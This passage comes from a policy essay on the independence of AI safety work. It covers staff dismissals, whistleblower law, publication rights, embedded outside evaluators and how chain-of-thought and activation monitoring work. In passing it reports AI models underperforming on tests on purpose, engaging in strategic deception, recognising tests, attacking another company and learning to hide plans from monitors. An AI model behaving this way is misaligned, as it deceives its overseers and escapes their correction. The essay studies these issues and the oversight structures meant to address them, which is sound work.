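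The two sides disagree less about what happened than the headlines suggest. Balesni accepts that he shared documents outside the company, and Wang accepts that she opened the email. The two sides dispute whether these actions broke the rules and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals. A manager's general support for outside work does not necessarily authorise sharing every document, so Balesni could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule. But a company that wanted to remove outspoken staff could probably find a technical breach in the records of almost anyone who worked closely with outsiders.

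By mid-October OpenAI had not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules that the three had broken. It may have had legitimate reasons, including employees' privacy and the secrecy of the information, but it could have published the rules without the evidence. If the rules were as clear as OpenAI says, publishing them would have answered the employees' strongest argument. Written reasons for each dismissal would also have shown whether Korbak's account of his meeting was right.

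OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He said this was normal at the company. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. Two such disputes in under three years suggest that staff and managers understood differently what staff could show to outsiders.

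### Why unclear rules deter staff

Employees respond to what they know about a dismissal, which may differ from what happened. OpenAI may be right that the three broke clear rules, but colleagues who have not seen the evidence cannot tell which rules or how serious the breach was. If the three are right, the company punished conduct it had accepted a month earlier. Either way, a cautious colleague will probably stop answering outsiders' questions.

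Suppose an evaluator thinks that each conversation with an outside organisation has a 1% chance of crossing a line she cannot see. After ten conversations, the chance that she has crossed it at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If dismissal would cost her $1 million in shares, her expected loss from those conversations is about $96,000, while the public gets most of the benefit. If the rule were clear, she could avoid saying what it prohibits and continue the conversations.

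The evidence that the dismissals silenced people is limited. Korbak et al., who had a stake in showing that the company had behaved badly, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. People familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic still talked to Mills the following month. Some employees may have moved from open discussion to anonymous leaks, which would be worse for both the company and outside evaluators.

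The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company should do this whichever account is true. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI has denied abandoning its safety commitments. One of those was to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Evaluators will get much less from that access if employees are afraid to answer their questions.

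### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant American law. It limits protection by job, subject and recipient, as do the other laws that might help:

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
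| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or an employee with power to investigate or correct it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Suspected fraud against shareholders and certain related offences | A federal agency, Congress, or a manager or internal investigator |
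| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, introduced in May 2025) | Employees and independent contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or internal investigator |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found that a chatbot harmed vulnerable users one at a time would probably have to rely on another law for protection.

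The second kind of report that SB 53 protects may be more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a company for breaking its own promises. The protection is weaker if those promises are vague, because an employee will struggle to show that the company broke them.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. An employee who sues over a punishment has to show that a protected report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Mishandling sensitive information could be such a reason, so the employee's lawyers would want to know how the company had treated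 similar conduct by others.

The law probably would not have protected the conduct central to the OpenAI dispute. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger is not the same as telling a federal authority. Balesni's conversations with executives could have qualified if they concerned a danger the law covers, but his conversations with outside safety organisations could not. Posting the letter publicly would not have qualified either.

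Sarbanes-Oxley has become more relevant to Anthropic's staff since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. An employee who believes the company has misled investors about a dangerous model can report suspected fraud under the act, but many safety problems involve no false statement to investors. The proposed federal law would also protect reports about serious dangers when no one has broken a law.

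None of the four protects an employee who goes straight to the press. The European Union's whistleblower directive allows public disclosure in limited cases, such as when an authority has not acted in time or the public faces imminent danger. American law's caution is reasonable, since an employee can misjudge what is safe to publish. But a regulator that receives a report may be unable to act on it or explain it publicly, and other researchers cannot test a finding they have not seen.

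### A workable publication right

A publication right for employees would cover completed evaluations, incident investigations and safety research. The company could still review every text before release, but it would have to follow rules that stopped review from becoming a veto:

1. **Deadline.** The company has 30 days to review a paper and five working days for a finding that bears on an imminent release. If it does not answer, the employee may publish. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, to fix a security flaw.
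2. **Grounds for redaction.** Reviewers may remove details that would help someone cause serious harm, unfixed security flaws, personal data, and trade secrets that readers do not need to understand the conclusion. They may not remove something because it is embarrassing, could bring a lawsuit or regulation, or would spoil a launch.
3. **Written reasons.** Reviewers mark each cut and state which ground applies. They may suggest changes to the conclusions, but the researchers decide.
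4. **Appeal.** A small panel outside management decides disputes within 14 days. It includes technical experts with permission to see the full text, and the company has to justify each cut.
5. **Notice of withholding.** The employee may say that the company removed something, and on what ground.

The deadlines are judgement calls. Thirty days may be short for reviewing a paper on biological weapons, but with a limit as long as DeepMind's reported six months, the model in question would often be replaced before the review ended. Five days is short enough for a review to finish before launch when an evaluator finds a danger a week ahead. It also gives the company a reason to have reviewers ready.

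The notice of withholding has a partial precedent in SB 53. A developer may redact the safety documents that the law requires it to publish, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Applying the same rules to employees' papers would be a fairly modest step.

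American intelligence agencies show why the appeal matters. The CIA reviews its former officers' writing before publication. A federal appeals court held in 1983 that the agency could censor only properly classified material, which rules out censoring something because it is embarrassing. Yet in 2019 five former government employees sued over the wider review system, calling it slow, vague and arbitrary. An appeals court ruled against them in 2021. Officials who both classify information and review manuscripts can stretch the definition of classified material, and an AI company that defined its own trade secrets could do the same.

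### Would it protect real secrets?

Most dangerous findings can be split into a conclusion that the public needs and details that it does not:

| Finding | What the employee could publish | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps novices to make a dangerous virus | That it helps, by how much, and how confident the researchers are | The prompts, the model's instructions and the laboratory steps |
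| A new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor | How many more bad actions monitors now miss | The training method |
| A model finds a flaw in widely used software | That it can find such flaws | The flaw itself, until its owner has had time to fix it |
| A chatbot makes some users dependent on it | The full result, without personal data | Nothing for fear of lawsuits |
| One simple trick disables the safeguards on every major model | Possibly nothing at first | Even the existence of the trick, for a limited time |

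The last case is the hardest because even a notice of withholding could do harm. Knowing that a simple trick exists would encourage people to look for it. The panel should be able to suspend the notice if the company tells the relevant government authority. The panel should review the suspension every 90 days, because otherwise a company could call anything too dangerous to mention.

Redacting papers one at a time also cannot fully protect trade secrets. A competitor might combine several harmless papers to work out a training method, or save months of research just by learning that a method works. The panel would therefore need to consider what a company had already published. In some cases it should accept a less precise conclusion, such as a range instead of an exact score, provided the change did not make the model look safer.

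A right to publish finished work could also encourage managers to stop studies early, because they could no longer suppress the results afterward. Meta's lawyers allegedly intervened while research was still under way. The right would therefore need to cover a record of each major safety study from its start, including who cancelled it and why. That record would still leave out the questions that staff learn not to propose.

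## Can outside evaluators inside the companies supply the independence?

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies can reach conclusions that no executive controls, but the companies still decide what the evaluators see. Under the agreements made in 2026, evaluators can usually tell readers when a company withheld evidence, which the company's own safety staff have no right to do. But the companies choose their evaluators and might not invite them back.

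### Why evaluators moved inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to non-public models or information. Until recently, most outsiders tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three weaknesses in this approach:

- A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the model that will replace it.
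- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

The Hugging Face incident arose so early in development that, according to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught it.

The third weakness has already affected Apollo Research's work. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its past assessments, records that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests in 2025. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had studied before.

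Some companies had already let outsiders examine more than a finished model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, it trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise its methods and results instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that their advice changed the final procedure, and that OpenAI explained why it rejected other recommendations. OpenAI's outside assessors also needed its approval before publishing anything.

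METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public version.

### The September pledges and OpenAI's pilot

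In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

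OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it plans to study | What OpenAI said it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, versions from during training, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
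| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | The model's internal workings, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of the model's versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |

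Goodfire adds the least independence. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

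The other three are more independent, but critics said their access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

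OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under a White House accord.

Starting small is reasonable because each additional person with full access increases the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, but that was equally true in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but he thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from a much stronger promise.

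### Transluce's agreement with OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its main terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before it started work. Its staff have six weeks of access from early December. They can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and read what the models write as they reason. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

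Transluce's staff can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether they do. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, because a long list of refusals would look bad. The disclosure works less well for evidence that Transluce does not know about, such as a worrying experiment that employees mention only on Slack.

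Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out its most effective critic. The published terms do not require OpenAI to explain a rejection.

Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides equipment and desks.

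Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. If they disagree about access or cuts, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The published terms don't specify who makes the final decision.

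The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Much of the argument for moving evaluators inside was that some dangers appear before release. If Transluce caught an internal model deceiving its overseers, it could not say so in its public report.

The Safety and Security Committee would find out, though, because it receives the full, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee otherwise depends heavily on executives for information, and Transluce gives it a second account that no one at OpenAI can soften. The findings may still arrive too late to affect any particular launch, since they come at the end of a fixed project and the evaluators are not there for every release.

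The terms are a clear improvement on the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025:

| Subject | 2025 contract excerpts and policy | Transluce's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Normally models close to release, with more when a test requires it | Released models and at least one internal model, with past tests and transcripts |
| Payment | OpenAI offers it to all assessors, and some decline | No fee, but free computing power |
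| Publication | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Transluce controls the text, and OpenAI can request cuts |
| Unreleased models | Results confidential unless OpenAI agrees | No published results on internal-only models |
| The contract's own terms | Confidential | Transluce has published the main ones |

The last change is important because, under a secret contract, readers could not tell why an evaluator had said nothing about a subject. There might have been no problem, or the company might have forbidden the evaluator to discuss it.

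### Apollo's rules for talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which tests their colleagues distrust, or which result surprised everyone. Apollo can talk only to OpenAI staff the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

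This rule will probably discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a result is unlikely to say so if the company hears about the conversation first. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees in October, and one says he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. But the rule makes clear whom staff may talk to, so an approved employee has less reason to fear breaking an unstated rule.

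Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects both readers and OpenAI from gossip or misunderstandings presented as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to obtain any other way.

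Apollo's terms on redaction are more specific than those Transluce has described. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could often find a confidential detail in an unfavourable finding, though, so the rule would be stronger if OpenAI had to justify each cut in writing.

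### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It meant to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterised the access the company had initially intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo in a memo, saying the access was less than OpenAI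 had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about the claims. Records from one part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but not what models had done during months of internal use. Chen's word "initially" could mean that OpenAI always meant to widen the access later. But in its announcement, OpenAI promised access to selected models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour in the first stage of the work.

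Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It accepted them anyway, perhaps because it would learn more from limited access than from refusing. Its public complaint shows that an evaluator can embarrass a company during a project but can do little else, since only OpenAI could widen the access.

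### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR in before either company made its September pledge. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains.

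They also saw test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and computing power, and surveys of employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). So in this assessment too, they appear to have had less access than the companies later promised, although ordinary employees may not have unrestricted access either.

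METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

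Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The report says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

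Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same, which could be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. Anthropic also let the main conclusion stand, but outsiders cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes independent scrutiny more valuable. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they had to trust Anthropic's before.

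One remedy would be to let a second outside group review the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. That would reveal no more secrets to competitors, and would show how much the conclusion depended on who reviewed the evidence.

### What one comparison can show about in-house bias

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" (Brinsa, 2026,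 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

So the public report understated the acceleration, even though its wording was consistent with the company's central estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

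The difference between the private and public versions of the August report is better evidence of softening than the difference between Anthropic's analysis and METR's. Two groups can honestly analyse the same data differently, and METR also had about two more months of data. The same company wrote both versions of the report at the same time, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain why one expressed more doubt than the other, though a desire to keep the public text simple might.

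This case is also a poor test of commercial pressure, because Anthropic's incentives were mixed. A faster pace could trigger extra safety obligations, which would give the company a reason to understate the pace. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed news that its models were improving twice as fast. Nobody has shown that either incentive affected the wording.

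One comparison cannot establish a bias in any case. If companies and outsiders differed only by chance, the company's version would look more reassuring about half the time. Five reassuring versions in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time:

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

Researchers would need many such pairs from several companies, ideally including some from before and after a company separated its evaluators from its executives. This would be the AI equivalent of Corwin and colleagues' work on banks. Still, the gap between the company's conclusions and the outsider's would probably understate the company's bias. If the company softened its conclusion by three points on some scale, and an outsider who hoped to be invited back softened theirs by one, the gap would be only two points.

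### Standards for embedded evaluators

Agreements that differ this much are hard for readers to compare. Three proposals would help, each in a different way.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it can disclose. Transluce will use the standard to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Readers can use such a standard to see quickly where an agreement falls short, and evaluators can cite it when a company offers less. But publishing bad conditions does not improve them, and readers may not know how much to discount the findings, which is the problem Sah raised about disclosure in medicine.

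Apollo Research sets a higher standard for access, arguing that evaluators need the same access as an employee. It also insists on "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo did not get employee-level access, but the agreement allowed it to complain about that publicly.

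Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The 2026 pilots look closest to the lowest level, because they are short and rely on the company to hand over accurate records. Labeling each audit with its level would stop a company from presenting a six-week review as a full audit. However, auditors do not yet know how to do everything the highest level requires.

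### What still depends on the company

Outside evaluators depend on companies most immediately for access. A company can influence an evaluation without falsifying anything by choosing which training run the evaluator studies. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected run and the agreed access. If a company offers its best-behaved model, an evaluator could accurately report finding no serious problem and still leave the public with a false impression. Letting the evaluator pick from a complete list of training runs would help.

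A subtler problem is that evaluators depend on companies to invite them back. Twelve of the 16 assessments on Apollo Research's list concern OpenAI models, so losing that one relationship would cost Apollo most of this work. The list also offers some evidence that harsh findings do not end a relationship. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and it assessed another Anthropic model that September. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The list shows no Anthropic model since then, though there could be many reasons for that. Evaluators would depend less on a company's goodwill if they had multi-year contracts that the company could not end because of a finding.

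Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be agreeable, and the companies can pay far more than a nonprofit. But a former employee may be an excellent evaluator, because they know where to look. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The Global Settlement's three-year ban on other work for the banks' outside monitors is a useful benchmark.

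Refusing a fee removes the most obvious financial pressure. But a nonprofit still has to raise money, and donors may prefer groups that the companies let in, so an evaluator that lost access could also lose funding. Free computing power also reduces the amount an evaluator has to raise.

A shared fund could pay evaluators without any company knowing whose work its money supported. Medical institutions tried something similar for research grants, and at two of them the companies withdrew. AI companies could also withdraw if contributions were voluntary. The banks' monitors also relied on money from the firms they reviewed, but those firms could not dismiss them at will.

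## What is the case for keeping safety work close to product development?

The best argument for keeping safety work close to product development is that many decisions affecting a model's safety happen during training, and a team that sees only the finished model is too late to change them. This is a strong reason for the people who build safety methods to work beside the people who train models, but a much weaker reason to let the builders judge whether their own methods worked.

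OpenAI gave a similar reason for its July 2026 merger. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He also said that the company was training and releasing models faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" (Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*). Faster releases leave less time to pass documents between departments, but they also put more pressure on the people who judge a model, so they are also a reason to protect those people.

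### Decisions made during training

Monitoring a model's chain of thought shows why the timing of safety work matters. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company rewards a model for its results and tries not to grade its written reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of that reasoning, so monitors can look for one there. If developers also rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might learn to write that and carry out the bad plan anyway. An evaluator who arrived a week before launch could not undo the effects of that training.

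OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to control its content. Hiding the reasoning also made the model harder for competitors to copy, so the design choice served both safety and commercial interests.

Being close to the developers let safety researchers influence these choices, but it has not kept chain-of-thought monitoring reliable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can depend on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models can also do more without writing any reasoning down.

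Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a broader argument for working on the newest models. It argues that some serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. The company also wants to see how methods change as models grow, and to gather convincing evidence if large models prove dangerous.

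These are good reasons for researchers to have access to the newest models, but they don't show that the researchers must answer to people who want to sell those models. They can also justify nearly any decision that keeps a company competitive as good for safety. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety plans, takes the view that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so it treats a shortage of computing power or a failed training run as a threat to that work.

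Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when it wrote that safety-motivated research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also planned to commit to not developing models beyond certain abilities unless it could meet safety standards. It later made such a commitment, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause.

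### Safeguards that run all day

Some safety work has to happen while a model is running. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a system that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

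A team that learned about training runs from monthly reports could not do this. But in its account, OpenAI does not explain who makes the decision if researchers call an alert false and safety staff disagree. The researchers may understand the run best, but they also want it to continue.

Integration can also protect resources for safety work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Because the rules require this extra computing power for every training run, it is harder to postpone than resources promised to a separate team, such as the computing power OpenAI vaguely promised Superalignment. Executives can still relax the rules, though, and OpenAI adopted them only after its agents had attacked another company.

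### Distance and influence

Separate teams can also be easy to close, because an executive can shut down a small, separately named team without stopping any product. Five months after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months.

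However, none of these teams appears to have had a guaranteed budget, protection against removal or a board that had to approve its closure. They were separate on the organisation chart but depended on the same executives as everyone else. Their fate is a good argument against separating a team in name only, but we can learn little from it about teams with real protection.

Supporters of integration also worry that a distant team will hear about problems too late, and that product staff will leave safety to someone else. Both concerns are plausible, but neither explains the best-documented case at OpenAI. Two employees warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, but they lacked the power to make anyone act.

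An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose an evaluator who works beside developers notices 90% of serious problems but reports only 60% of those without softening them. A distant evaluator notices 50% and reports 95% of those faithfully. The shares of all problems that reach decision-makers intact are

$$0.90 \times 0.60 = 54\% \qquad 0.50 \times 0.95 \approx 48\%$$

Distancing evaluators from product development makes the result slightly worse. But an evaluator with a protected job and nearly all the same access might notice 85% of problems and faithfully report 85% of those, or 72% of the total. Separation therefore helps only if it makes evaluators more candid without making them much less informed.

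OpenAI's delays in August and September 2026 are the best evidence that safety staff kept some influence after the merger, though the company made them under public scrutiny. Departures are weak evidence against this. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. She left in July, and the article gives no evidence that the merger was the reason.

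### Who pays for safety methods

Companies have a commercial reason to fund some safety research. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Pachocki calls it key to training early AI assistants and cites it as evidence that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. Anthropic argues that, although it also made money, it was real safety research because later safety methods built on it.

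That argument is convincing, but customers pay to fix the failures they notice. A model that invents legal cases will lose business quickly, while one that would deceive its developers only in rare circumstances may sell very well. Customers may even prefer some bad behaviour, such as flattery. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) accepts that alignment work has both commercial and safety value, and recommends that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support the part that reduces accidents or misuse.

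Integration also makes it easier to hire safety researchers. Those who develop methods will probably want to see them used in the newest models, and strict separation could drive them away, as it seems to have done with star analysts on Wall Street.

### Separating builders from judges

The most promising compromise is to integrate the research that builds safety methods with product development, and to separate the evaluation, sign-off and incident investigation that judge those methods. Anthropic's 2023 essay describes a similar division of research, in which a "blue team" develops ways to make models safer and a "red team" tries to expose the limits of those methods. The compromise would also have the two teams report to different people, which the essay does not propose.

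Suppose researchers develop a way to train a model to admit when it has cheated on a task. They work with the model's developers every day, run their own tests and change the method when it fails. Once they think it works, a separate team tries the model on tasks the researchers have never seen. The testers can ask the researchers anything, but the researchers' manager cannot set the pass mark, edit the result or review the testers' performance. If the model later hides its cheating from a customer, someone who worked on neither the method nor the tests leads the investigation.

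Pachocki does not propose this structure, but he gives a reason to care about the testers' independence. He thinks OpenAI's ability to check its alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations. If he is right, a biased test could do more damage than a mediocre training method, because the company would not know the method had failed.

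OpenAI's merger moved in the opposite direction. Gizmodo notes that Mia Glaese, who took over the safety teams, was also head of alignment. She therefore oversees both the people who build safety methods and the people who test whether models are safe. She may handle both jobs fairly, but a poor test result could reflect badly on her own programme.

The compromise should still hold product teams responsible for safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Developers could write the safety case, since they know the system best, and a separate team could try to find flaws in it. Product staff would then have to explain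 why their model was safe rather than wait for someone else to object.

### Where the division is hard

A company may have only a few people who understand a method well enough to build it or judge it. Anthropic placed some of its research on honesty on the border between building methods and judging them. One workable rule is that people may not sign off on a safeguard they helped build, though they may explain it to the evaluators and point out its weaknesses. Experts could also switch between building and judging from one model to the next, with a gap before they judged former colleagues' work. A small company might still have to bring in an outsider.

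Safety tests are also difficult to separate from product development. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment to guide its training, launch and safety plans. Developers need those results to improve the model. But they could also tune the model until it passes, so evaluators need a second set of tests that developers never see. That set also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn something about its contents from every failed launch review.

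Evaluators also rely on systems and records that developers control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of measurement: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The monitoring depends on the company's own systems, which, before the Hugging Face attack, did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. An independent evaluator who read only the monitoring records would have missed any problems in the runs that were not covered.

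Evaluators could check the tools by secretly planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. They could also bring their own tools. Transluce, for example, can use some of its own tools and tests in its OpenAI pilot. Neither approach helps if a change in training has made the model's reasoning unreadable, so evaluators should have a say before developers make such a change.

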